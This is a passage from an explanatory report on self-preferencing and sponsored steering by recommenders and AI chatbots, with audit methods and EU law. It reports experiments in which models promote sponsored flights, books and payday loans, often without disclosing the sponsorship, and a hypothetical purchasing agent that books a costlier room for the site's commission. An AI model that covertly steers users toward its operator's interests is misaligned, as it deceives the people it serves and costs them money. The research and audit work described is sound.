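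The last request almost eliminated the bias and takes only about thirty tokens (the word fragments that models process). However, it specified the cheapest acceptable flight, and in this test the cheapest flight was always the unsponsored one, so the user had in effect made the decision herself. Someone choosing a novel or a hotel for her mother can't state her criterion that precisely, which is often why she asked for advice. A table also can't show her an option that the operator removed before the list reached the model.

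Maier and colleagues say that harmful products are an exception, but they didn't try their requests on the payday loans. Without any added request, the twelve models promoted the loans in 1,158 of 1,200 replies. The researchers argue that a person in financial distress can't compare offers, so the model's training is their only protection. That is plausible, though asking for the yearly cost of every way to borrow might well help. The count is also rough because it included any reply containing phrases such as "payday loan", even as a warning. The researchers estimated the resulting error at below 2 percent after reading 30 replies, which are too few to support such a precise figure.

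The rates for flights also depend on which language model classifies the replies. Both teams used one for this task. When Maier and colleagues used three different models to classify the same 1,000 replies, the share recommending the sponsored flight was 47, 65 or 71 percent, depending on the model. With all three, the bias nearly disappeared after the table request, so that finding is much more reliable than any single rate.

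### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

In both sets of experiments, researchers wrote the instructions. The results show what current models can do and what they tend to do when an operator asks, but they don't show that any company has given a model such instructions.

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on the free tier and on Go, its low-cost subscription (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, also from OpenAI, reports that by 21 October the business covered 89 countries and had attracted over 100,000 advertisers. In October, OpenAI also introduced a format that shows picture advertisements while ChatGPT generates an image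 (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

OpenAI promises that advertisers have no influence on ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes one system that writes the reply and another that searches for matching advertisements using queries drawn from the conversation. A language model also suggests candidate advertisements based on the chat. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that the advertising system runs auctions.

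If that is accurate, OpenAI has no direct stake in which product an answer names, but it does have a stake in whether people click on the advertisement below. A chatbot could earn more by leaving users slightly undecided, just as a shop can make paid positions more valuable by worsening its unpaid results. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but separate systems alone would not prevent it.

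NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users can't check the promise, because they can't see how OpenAI trains its models. But outsiders have been able to check the advertisements. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, written for the Brookings Institution, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss a large analysis of who sees them. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the three researchers and Ro Encarnación created 91 simulated users from areas with different incomes and ethnic make-up, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers. The advertisements were clearly separate from the answers and mostly promoted a company rather than a particular product.

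Accounts from poorer areas saw more advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income was associated with 2 percent lower odds of getting an advertisement, which would compound to about 64 percent lower odds over a difference of $50,000. The researchers can't say why, but advertisers may have targeted those areas, or the simulated users may have talked about different things. Their audit shows that OpenAI kept advertisements visibly separate from answers in this early phase, but they did not test whether the answers themselves favored advertisers over other companies.

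In September 2026 OpenAI moved closer to the persuasive chatbot of the e-book experiment when its *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which are advertiser-sponsored agents that users can chat with after clicking on an advertisement. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in iNews24's *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로*, reports that the agent can answer questions about the product, and that OpenAI labels the chat as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier conversations. A user who has clicked on a brand's advertisement knows whose interests the agent serves, whereas most of the e-book readers did not. But the e-book experiment gives some reason to doubt how well a label protects users once the conversation has started.

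Rivals have been more cautious. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). In the spring, Search Engine Land (2026) found no sponsored buttons in the answers of Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, but noted that Google had not ruled them out. Google does sell advertising around AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search engine. According to Maier and colleagues, these ads arrived on desktop computers in May 2025. Shops and travel sites have a more direct conflict of interest, because their assistants recommend products that the platforms earn money from selling. Wu and colleagues point to the assistants of Amazon, Expedia and Booking.com.

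### What chatbots recommend when nobody has rigged them

In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues audited the product advice that ordinary users get (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). They took 117 shopping questions that real people had typed into chatbots and submitted each three times, from the Netherlands, to the public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, to Google's AI Overviews, and to the developer interfaces (APIs) for OpenAI's and Google's models. This produced 1,536 responses. The table covers only the responses that came from the public services and named a product or brand.

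| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Overlap in products when asked again | 18% | 29% | 42% |

ChatGPT usually presents its recommendation as a personal pick. A traveller who reads "I'd book the Riverside" has more reason to take it as advice than one who sees the Riverside at the top of a list.

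Yet ChatGPT's picks change when it is asked the same question again. The overlap between its answers, meaning the products two answers share divided by all the different products they name, was below 25 percent. Two answers that each name five phones and share two would overlap by 25 percent. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. ChatGPT's answers to the same question differed from each other about as much as they differed from Google's AI Overviews. Someone who follows such a pick is therefore relying partly on chance, whatever the operator's motives.

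In the audit, identical questions were sent a fraction of a second apart to the public chatbots and their developer interfaces (APIs). The websites cited in the two sets of answers overlapped by only 12 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent for Gemini. Much of this research relies on APIs, so its findings may not carry over to the public products. The audit did not test for bias towards advertisers.

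### Agents that buy

Some systems also handle the purchase. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting users buy from merchants such as Etsy and Walmart without leaving ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. A purchasing agent goes further by choosing the product for the user.

An instruction to such an agent nearly always leaves it some freedom. Suppose the traveller tells it to book any good room in Lisbon for under €150. The Station at €60, the Old Town at €100 and the Riverside at €140 all qualify. If the agent belongs to the hotel site, it can follow her instruction and still book the Riverside, which earns the site €28 in commission instead of €9 and leaves her with €30 of surplus instead of €60. She never sees the other two rooms, so she has no list that might make her suspicious.

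Asking for a specific company doesn't always stop a chatbot from promoting a sponsor. In another of their tests, Wu and colleagues had users ask to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative instead of just booking the flight, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about prices, times or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average and left out the price 21 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never praised the sponsored flight over the requested one, but it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship.

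The AI models tested so far respond to a product's position on the page, even when they shop on the user's behalf. In principle, an agent that works for the user rather than the shop should be harder to steer, because it could read all 400 listings without getting tired. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2026) sent agents to a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions and labels. Position affected what the agents bought, though different models favoured different places on the page. Small changes to a product's description could also increase its sales substantially, which gives sellers a reason to write for the software instead of the customer. Advertisers have also begun to address agents directly. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that supply agents with tools and insert advertisements among them.

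The agents in the mock shop tended to avoid products tagged "sponsored", unlike most of the e-book readers who saw such a tag. They also favoured products that the shop itself endorsed. If customers used agents like these, a shop might sell fewer labelled advertisements, but it would have a stronger reason to endorse the products that earn it the most.

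## How outsiders can tell bias from relevance

Different objectives can produce the same page, so users and sellers often can't tell, as Franck and Peitz note, whether an item is prominent because of relevance, payment or self-preferencing. In an audit, someone outside the company systematically tests an agent's outputs and has to infer the reason for a ranking from the results.

### Comparing similar items

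A common method is regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with several others at once. For a shop that sells its own brand, it might look like this:

rank = a + b × price + c × rating + d × own

"Own" is 1 for the operator's items and 0 for all others, and d is the difference in rank between the operator's items and rival items with the same price and rating. Rank 1 is the top, so a negative d means that the operator's items rank higher than their price and rating explain. An auditor can estimate d using only information that shoppers can see. Farronato and colleagues measured the advantage of Amazon's brands this way.

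As in the Amazon study, the weakness is that d also picks up any appeal missing from the data. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, simulated markets in which they set the true bias and hid one of the two features that drove sales. The regression identified the bias correctly in 78 percent of runs, but was right in only 13 percent of the runs without bias. The operator's products had an average rank of 14 both when it strongly favoured them and when it didn't favour them but the hidden feature made them popular.

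Adding more features can cause the opposite error. Haupt (2026) warns in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* about features that act as a proxy for ownership. If a shop favours whatever ships from its own warehouses, and all of its own brands ship from there, a regression that controls for the delivery method will make the favouritism look like a reward for good delivery.

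In *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023) avoid part of the problem by comparing a product with itself. When several sellers offer an identical product, Amazon makes one of them the default seller, known as the holder of the "buy box", and the default changes every 82 hours on average. They checked whether a product became more visible in searches when Amazon itself was the default seller. The product's hidden appeal can't explain such a change, because the product stays the same. They found a detectable advantage in only one of eight samples. The method doesn't work for Amazon's own brands, which have no other seller.

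### Comparing sales at the same rank

An outcome test measures what happens after the agent has ranked the items. Economists developed it to study discrimination. For example, if a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be holding minority applicants to a higher standard.

Suppose that 4 percent of viewers buy the operator's own items when they are ranked first, and 6 percent buy rivals' items ranked first. Both get the same boost from being first. If the operator ranked purely by expected sales, and the searches and viewers were comparable, its own items should sell about as well as rivals' in that position. The gap suggests that the operator accepts lower expected sales from its own items when deciding what to rank first. If 6 percent of viewers would have bought the rival item in second place had it been ranked first, the operator is giving up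 two sales per 100 viewers to promote its own item.

An auditor should first check that the gap isn't chance. With 1,000 viewers in each group, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, so a gap of two points barely passes. There are also several innocent explanations:

- **Price.** If the operator's items cost €30 and rivals' cost €20, both bring in €1.20 per viewer. An operator that ranks by revenue would treat them equally, whoever owns them. An independent adviser wouldn't rank by revenue, but this is a different bias from self-preferencing.
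- **Novelty.** An agent may put a new item first for a while to learn how well it sells. If more of the operator's items are new, their average will be lower. The auditor can compare items of the same age and check whether rivals' new items get the same trial.
- **A different mix of users.** The operator's items may come first more often in searches by people who are only browsing.

The table shows how the mix of users alone could produce the whole gap.

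| Items in position 1 | Viewers ready to buy | Viewers browsing | All viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own | 25 of 250 buy (10%) | 15 of 750 buy (2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Rivals' | 50 of 500 buy (10%) | 10 of 500 buy (2%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |

Average sales rates can mislead even when the viewers are alike. Suppose the best-selling item always comes first. The operator's items win searches in which the best item sells to 4 percent of viewers. Rivals' winning items also sell to 4 percent in 60 percent of the searches they win, but sell to 9 percent in the other 40 percent, so they average 6 percent. The averages differ even though the operator has favoured nobody. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, used 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina to show that this problem can produce misleading results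 in practice. To tell whether an operator sets a lower bar for its own items, an outsider has to examine the close calls, which an average mixes with the easy ones.

Random placement is a better way to test for bias when items are closely matched. Haupt considers a ranking free of favouritism if ownership doesn't affect an item's position once one accounts for how well the item would do at each position. If customers prefer the operator's products because they arrive reliably, that counts as merit. He proposes taking items that the operator predicts will do equally well and choosing at random which one gets the prominent place. An outsider would need the operator's predictions to do this, but without them could still swap the top two results for some volunteers and see which order leads to more sales.

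In Reimers and Waldfogel's simulation, the outcome test was right 98 percent of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the test's accuracy, because they gave rank the same effect on every product's sales, as the test assumes. They also ran both tests on real rankings.

| Items tested | Regression | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own e-books among about 50 daily deals | 5.2 places too high | 42.9 places too high |
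| Chain hotels on Expedia | 0.7 places too low | 2.1 places too low |
| Major-label songs on Spotify's New Music Friday | 1.2 places too high | 4.2 places too low |

For Spotify, the tests' results differ even on the direction of the bias. Reimers and Waldfogel prefer the outcome test when sales data are available. But Jürgensmeier and Skiera point out that it can give the wrong result when something other than the recommendation affects sales. A record company's advertising, for example, may bring a song listeners whatever its place on the playlist. The e-book result is also uncertain because the researchers had only sales estimates. These may not have separated purchases from borrowing through Amazon's subscription service, which includes nearly all of Amazon's own titles.

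### Collecting what the agent shows

Auditors can use automated test accounts, programs that search, scroll or watch as a user would. Because auditors control each account's history, they can create two accounts that differ only in location or in videos watched. *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces* (2024) used automated collection to record more than 70,000 contests for Amazon's buy box in four countries over two weeks, starting from 100 popular searches. But operators can block such programs. The company that supplied Jürgensmeier and Skiera's data made about a million searches a day without logging in, because Amazon would have denied access to logged-in accounts. As a result, the data contain no personalised results. Test accounts also can't show what real people would buy or believe. And as the chatbot audit found, a developer interface may give different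 answers from the public product.

Browser extensions record what real people see and can also change it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an extension took the first 50 to 100 posts or comments from a volunteer's Facebook, X or Reddit feed and sent the text to the researchers' server. It then displayed a reordered feed, which could include added posts. Because the new rankings were assigned at random, the researchers could measure their effects without the platforms' help.

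Few people take part in studies that use browser extensions, and those who do may be unusual. Of the 17,095 people who installed one such extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. The one Farronato and colleagues used worked only in Chrome on a computer. Extensions also can't record options that the agent rejected before building the page.

Users can donate data that a browser extension would miss. Farronato and colleagues asked participants for their Amazon order histories back to January 2022, which include purchases made before the study. Order histories show what people bought but not what Amazon showed them first, so an auditor can't use them to detect bias in a ranking without other records.

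Published code, such as X's, shows what a ranking rewards. But an outsider can't tell from the code alone which posts will rise, because that also depends on predictions the agent makes from users' data. Internal logs are more useful, since they can record each item's position, who saw it and whether they bought it. Internal documents can reveal the purpose of a ranking, as they did in the Coupang case.

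Some researchers get access by working with the operator. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes collaborations with Meta, Twitter and Reddit that produced some of the largest experiments on social media but also made researchers dependent on the companies. An operator can decide which experiments to allow and can change its system during one, as Facebook did with its emergency measures in 2020.

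### From a difference in rank to a finding of harm

Franck and Peitz list four questions for anyone assessing a ranking: how to measure visibility and its effect on choices, which alternative ranking to compare it with, what drives any difference in treatment, and whether that difference causes the alleged harm.

An item's average rank is a poor measure of visibility, because some searches are much more common than others. Jürgensmeier and Skiera use this formula instead:

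visibility = Σ (number of searches × chance of a click at the item's rank)

An item's visibility is summed over all the search terms for which it appears. Suppose one pack of batteries ranks first for a term with 1,000 searches a month, and 30 percent of people click on the first result. Its visibility is 300. A rival pack that ranks fourth for a term with 20,000 searches a month, where 6 percent click on the fourth result, has a visibility of 1,200. An auditor who looked only at rank would conclude that the shop favours the first pack.

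Whether a ranking counts as biased depends on the ranking it is compared with. Reimers and Waldfogel treat a ranking as unbiased if it maximises some weighted total of consumers' and sellers' gains. An operator could therefore rank by revenue and still be unbiased by their definition, although it would depart from the independent-advice benchmark. They estimate that favouritism in Amazon's e-book rankings reduced consumer surplus by 3.3 percent and total revenue by 5.3 percent, but stress that these figures mainly illustrate the method.

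To find out what causes a difference, an auditor can look for moments when one possible cause changes and the others stay the same, as the buy-box comparison does. If a hotel rises in the rankings soon after it agrees to pay a higher commission, and its price and reviews haven't changed, the commission is the likely reason.

Harm is harder to establish because sellers respond to the ranking rule. Suppose a site ranks hotels by their estimated worth alone, and travellers book whichever comes first. Hotel A is worth €150 to a traveller and charges €100. Hotel B is worth €110 and charges €70. A room costs either hotel €60 to provide. Hotel A comes first, so the traveller books it and gets a surplus of €50.

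The site then switches to the score v − 2p, which subtracts twice the price from the estimated worth. At current prices, A scores −50 and B scores −30, so the site ranks B first and the traveller's surplus falls to €40. An auditor who holds prices fixed would report a loss of €10.

But hotel A can regain first place by cutting its price. B can't charge less than its cost of €60, where it scores −10, and A beats that score at any price below €80. The traveller then books A with a surplus of just over €70, and the estimated loss of €10 becomes a gain of more than €20. This result depends on costs. If A's room cost €95 to provide, A couldn't score above −40, so B could raise its price to almost €75 and still come first, and the loss would grow to nearly €15.

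In Zhang's model, rewarding low prices has a similar double effect. At given prices, it pushes down high-quality sellers, because they tend to charge more, but it also gives every seller a reason to charge less. Reimers and Waldfogel hold prices fixed, citing evidence that when Amazon's own brands fell about ten places after the company was designated a gatekeeper, their prices didn't change relative to other products. This evidence supports their assumption only for short-run prices at Amazon.

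### Access to platforms' data

Outsiders have lost some of their easiest ways to collect data. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X withdrew its free research API in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. Smart Data Research UK's *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (2026) reports that researchers still face significant barriers. Operators have some legitimate reasons to be cautious, since logs contain personal information and detailed ranking rules can help spammers.

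Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on platforms' duties towards users, gives researchers a legal way to get data from platforms and search engines that reach at least a tenth of the EU's population each month, or about 45 million people. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026. ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the law has no category for very large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

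*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to get data from platforms. For publicly accessible data, such as public posts, they apply directly to the company. For restricted data, a national regulator vets the researchers and sends the company a request on their behalf. Before applying for restricted data, researchers must consider whether public data would be enough.

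The vetting system opened in October 2025. By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests, but none had yet obtained access, according to a Commission official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The official said the process was improving. The day before, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to help launch the first requests. To help later applicants, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) have published an account of their own rejected request, *If at first you don't succeed*.

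The law gives vetted researchers access to data only for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, fundamental rights or children. Reimers and Waldfogel say it is unclear whether self-preferencing qualifies. Researchers testing whether a shop favours its own brands may therefore have no right to the sales records they need, although a regulator could obtain them for enforcement.

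Researchers and platforms also disagree about what "data" means, because the DSA doesn't define it. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take it to mean only predefined sets of aggregated and anonymised figures. Such figures could be useless for an outcome test. In the earlier example, total sales at each position alone would show the auditor the 4 and 6 percent but not the mix of users that explains the gap.

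## Rules on disclosure, opt-outs and manipulative design

Besides providing for researchers' access to data, the Digital Services Act has rules on recommendation agents that concern users directly. These rules overlap with EU consumer law and with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The three sets of laws require operators to explain their rankings, offer an alternative, avoid certain techniques or reduce certain risks, but none requires them to rank options in the user's interest.

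| What the operator must do | Rule | Whom the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Explain its main ranking criteria | DSA, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small companies |
| Disclose paid ranking | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses that show consumers search results |
| Offer an option without profiling | DSA, Article 38 | Platforms and search engines with about 45 million EU users a month |
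| Avoid deceptive interfaces | DSA, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small companies |
| Avoid seriously harmful manipulation | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Companies that supply or use AI systems |
| Assess and reduce risks to society | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Platforms and search engines with about 45 million EU users a month |

### Explaining the ranking

Under Article 27, a platform has to set out the main criteria behind its recommendations in its terms and conditions, in plain language, and give reasons for their relative importance. Since May 2022, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has required shopping sites that let people search among products from different sellers to explain their main ranking criteria on a page people can reach directly from the results. These sites also have to disclose any payment a seller made specifically to rank higher. Concealing such a payment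 is unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show that the concealment changed anyone's decision.

A hotel can pay for a better ranking through a higher commission. If the Old Town hotel in Lisbon agrees to raise its commission from 15 to 20 percent in return for a better ranking, the site has to tell travellers. The site's duty is less clear when every hotel pays the same percentage and the site's formula favours bookings that earn it more. No hotel has then bought its ranking, so the site may only have to list its own revenue among the ranking criteria.

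Neither law requires the site to publish its weights. A small change in the weight on commission can reverse the order of the three Lisbon rooms, but a statement that the site considers price, reviews and commission would be true both before and after the change.

Hardly anyone would read the explanation that Article 27 requires, because it appears in the same kind of document as a software licence agreement. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. The explanation may still be useful to regulators and journalists, because an operator that publishes a false description of its ranking can face legal action, as Trivago did.

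People do see a label beside an item, but its effect depends on the wording and on what they infer from it. Benjamin Edelman and Duncan Gilchrist (2012) changed the labels on search advertisements for a random group of users. People who saw "paid advertisement" clicked on about a quarter fewer advertisements than people who saw "sponsored link" or "ad". By contrast, when Navdeep Sahni and Harikesh Nair ran an experiment with about 200,000 users of a restaurant search app, telling people that a listing was an advertisement raised calls to the restaurant by 77 percent, apparently because they took advertising as a sign of quality. In the e-book experiment, a label and a warning together had no clear effect on how many people chose a promoted book. A disclosure rule can therefore inform users and still leave the operator's influence largely unchanged, or even increase it.

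### A feed without profiling

Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests. A chronological feed qualifies, and so could a list of the most popular videos. The rule doesn't restrict what the recommender optimises for, so a hotel site could comply by using no personal data and showing every traveller the same list, ranked by the commission each hotel pays.

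EU DisinfoLab's *David vs Goliath in the DSA era* counts 57 words in the Digital Services Act's article on non-profiled feeds, which does not specify how easy this option must be to find. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took Meta to court over this issue in 2025. Facebook and Instagram had a non-profiled feed, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps switched them back to the profiled feed when they moved around the app or reopened it.

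On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom against Meta in summary proceedings. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court found a breach of Article 27, which also requires platforms with several ranking options to let users choose between them directly and easily. According to Kienhuis Legal's *National application of the DSA in dispute against Meta*, the automatic switching back was a dark pattern (a deceptive or manipulative interface) prohibited by Article 25. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the court ordered Meta to put the option within easy reach for the home page, short videos and comments, and to keep users' choices until they changed them.

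The court gave Meta two weeks to comply. Meta said this was impossible and won a limited postponement (EDRi, *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit*, 2025). It changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026 (DSA Observatory, *Ineffective by design*, 2026). Meta also appealed, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against it on 10 March 2026 (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026) and doubled the maximum penalty for non-compliance to €10 million (Digital Watch, *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*). Meta has not had to pay this penalty.

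Bits of Freedom then spent months testing whether Meta had obeyed the order. Its policy adviser Rejo Zenger describes the difficulties in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026). Meta introduced the changes in stages, and two months after many users had received them, at least 4 percent still had the old interface. Meta also often showed two versions of the same screen to different groups, so the testers couldn't tell an A/B test from a fault or a failure to comply. Zenger concludes that Meta now appears to follow the whole order. Meta has taken the case to the highest Dutch court.

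The case shows that a small organisation can enforce the DSA without waiting for the European Commission, though not that many Dutch users have changed feeds. X's chronological feed is one tap away, yet most participants in the 2023 experiment were using the algorithmic default at the start. Switching may also have little effect, since turning the algorithm off didn't detectably change participants' political opinions.

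An option without profiling can also be much less useful. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Tianshu Sun and colleagues, reports an experiment in which the Chinese shopping company Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose the products on some customers' home pages. Those customers clicked and bought far less from the page. If most people who try such an option dislike it and stop using it, the operator has little reason to improve it.

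### Deceptive interfaces and manipulative AI

Article 25 of the DSA bans platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for breaking this rule. X sold the blue tick that used to mark verified accounts, so users could take it as proof that X had checked who was behind an account.

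Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers, so most tricks that get people to buy things still fall under consumer law. The article also mentions platforms but not search engines, so it may not protect users of ChatGPT, which the Commission treats as a search engine.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025 and carries the law's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. To prove a violation, a regulator has to establish five things. The e-book chatbot that promoted sponsored titles and hid what it was doing is a useful test case if we assume a European shop ran it.

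- A company supplies or uses an AI system. The shop plainly does.
- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Praise for a product isn't enough, because the law's preamble says that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. An instruction to promote certain books and conceal it is a much stronger case. The word "purposefully" seems to excuse an agent that has merely learned what sells, but the Commission's guidelines of 2025 accept that a system can pick up manipulative techniques without its maker intending it.
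- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. Giving caveats for rival books and leaving them out for sponsored ones arguably does this, since readers relied on the chatbot's descriptions.
- People make a decision they would not otherwise have made. No one can prove this for a single reader. Across groups, however, people were about one and a half times as likely to choose a sponsored book from the concealing chatbot as from one that only put such books first. The law also protects groups of people, so a comparison like this might satisfy a court.
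- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. A $7 book that the reader may enjoy does not.

The chatbot therefore meets every part of the test except the last, and so would the site that steers a traveller to the Riverside and costs her €30 of surplus. A chatbot that talked someone in debt into a payday loan could meet the last part too. The preamble also counts harm that builds up over time, which might cover an assistant that slightly overcharges the same person every week for years. It is much less clear that a regulator could add together losses of a few euros each across a million customers.

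Consumer law is the more likely remedy for ordinary steering. Under the directive, a regulator has to show that a misleading practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, but not that it causes serious harm. If the shop concealed that publishers had paid for the recommendations, the ban on undisclosed paid ranking might also apply. The ban covers answers to a search query, and the directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology produces it.

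### Risk duties and the TikTok findings

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require the largest services to assess the risks their systems create, for example to children, mental health or elections, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The assessment must cover the recommender's design, and regulators can enforce these duties without showing that the recommender deceived anyone.

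On 6 November 2026 the Commission used these articles against TikTok's "For You" feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls the result a rabbit hole and says it can damage mental health, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. The algorithm treats repeated watching of upsetting material as a positive sign of interest, according to the full press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), but someone may watch a weight-loss video because it worries her.

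Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. Officials said that a "what I eat in a day" video looks harmless alone but does damage through repetition. The investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said they did not need the exact algorithm.

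The Commission says TikTok fell short of its duty by not properly analysing some of these risks, which it had recognised in its own assessments, and by using safeguards that don't work. It considers TikTok's "dispersion" techniques, meant to break up runs of similar videos, ineffective. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time.

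In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined the risk report that TikTok published in 2025. TikTok rated the risks of online engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Part of its evidence for the improvement was the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok leaves up, so removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video in a row on the same sad theme. TikTok also reported how many people had used the tools that users operate themselves, but not whether those tools helped.

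TikTok probably has better evidence. Martin mentions an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which showed that the company had kept about 10 percent of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to limit repeated exposure. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing that group with other users would show how much the changes reduced runs of similar videos.

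TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company can examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any decision. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Outsiders can't judge the dispute well yet, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. Recorded feeds can establish that TikTok repeats a theme, but the Commission needs other evidence to show that the repetition makes viewers ill. Unpleasant content doesn't necessarily harm everyone who sees it, since people felt worse in the experiment where an extension hid toxic posts.

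A Commission official told journalists that the investigation addressed "a business model". Earlier in 2026, the DSA Observatory (2026), a group of researchers who follow the law, had argued in a policy brief that the DSA does not directly address harmful engagement-driven design. Both can be right, since Articles 34 and 35 never mention engagement and the Commission has to address it through the risks it creates, which takes time. The Berlin campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that these are the fifth preliminary findings against TikTok, and complains that the company has so far faced no far-reaching consequences.

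In September 2026, the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation inspired this provision. If the word "solely" stays, an operator might comply by adding a few survey answers to a formula that still consists mostly of predicted watch time.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

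On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. The law firm Goodwin (2025) had expected the act to enter into force in late 2027 at the earliest, which would mean it applied to companies from late 2028.

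Article 10 of the proposal would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but it would apply to every business with an online interface, so it would also cover chatbots and small shops. The proposal adds ten digital practices to the list of those that are always unfair, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could extend that part of the list without new legislation. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), the Commission, which can currently only coordinate national authorities, could also investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

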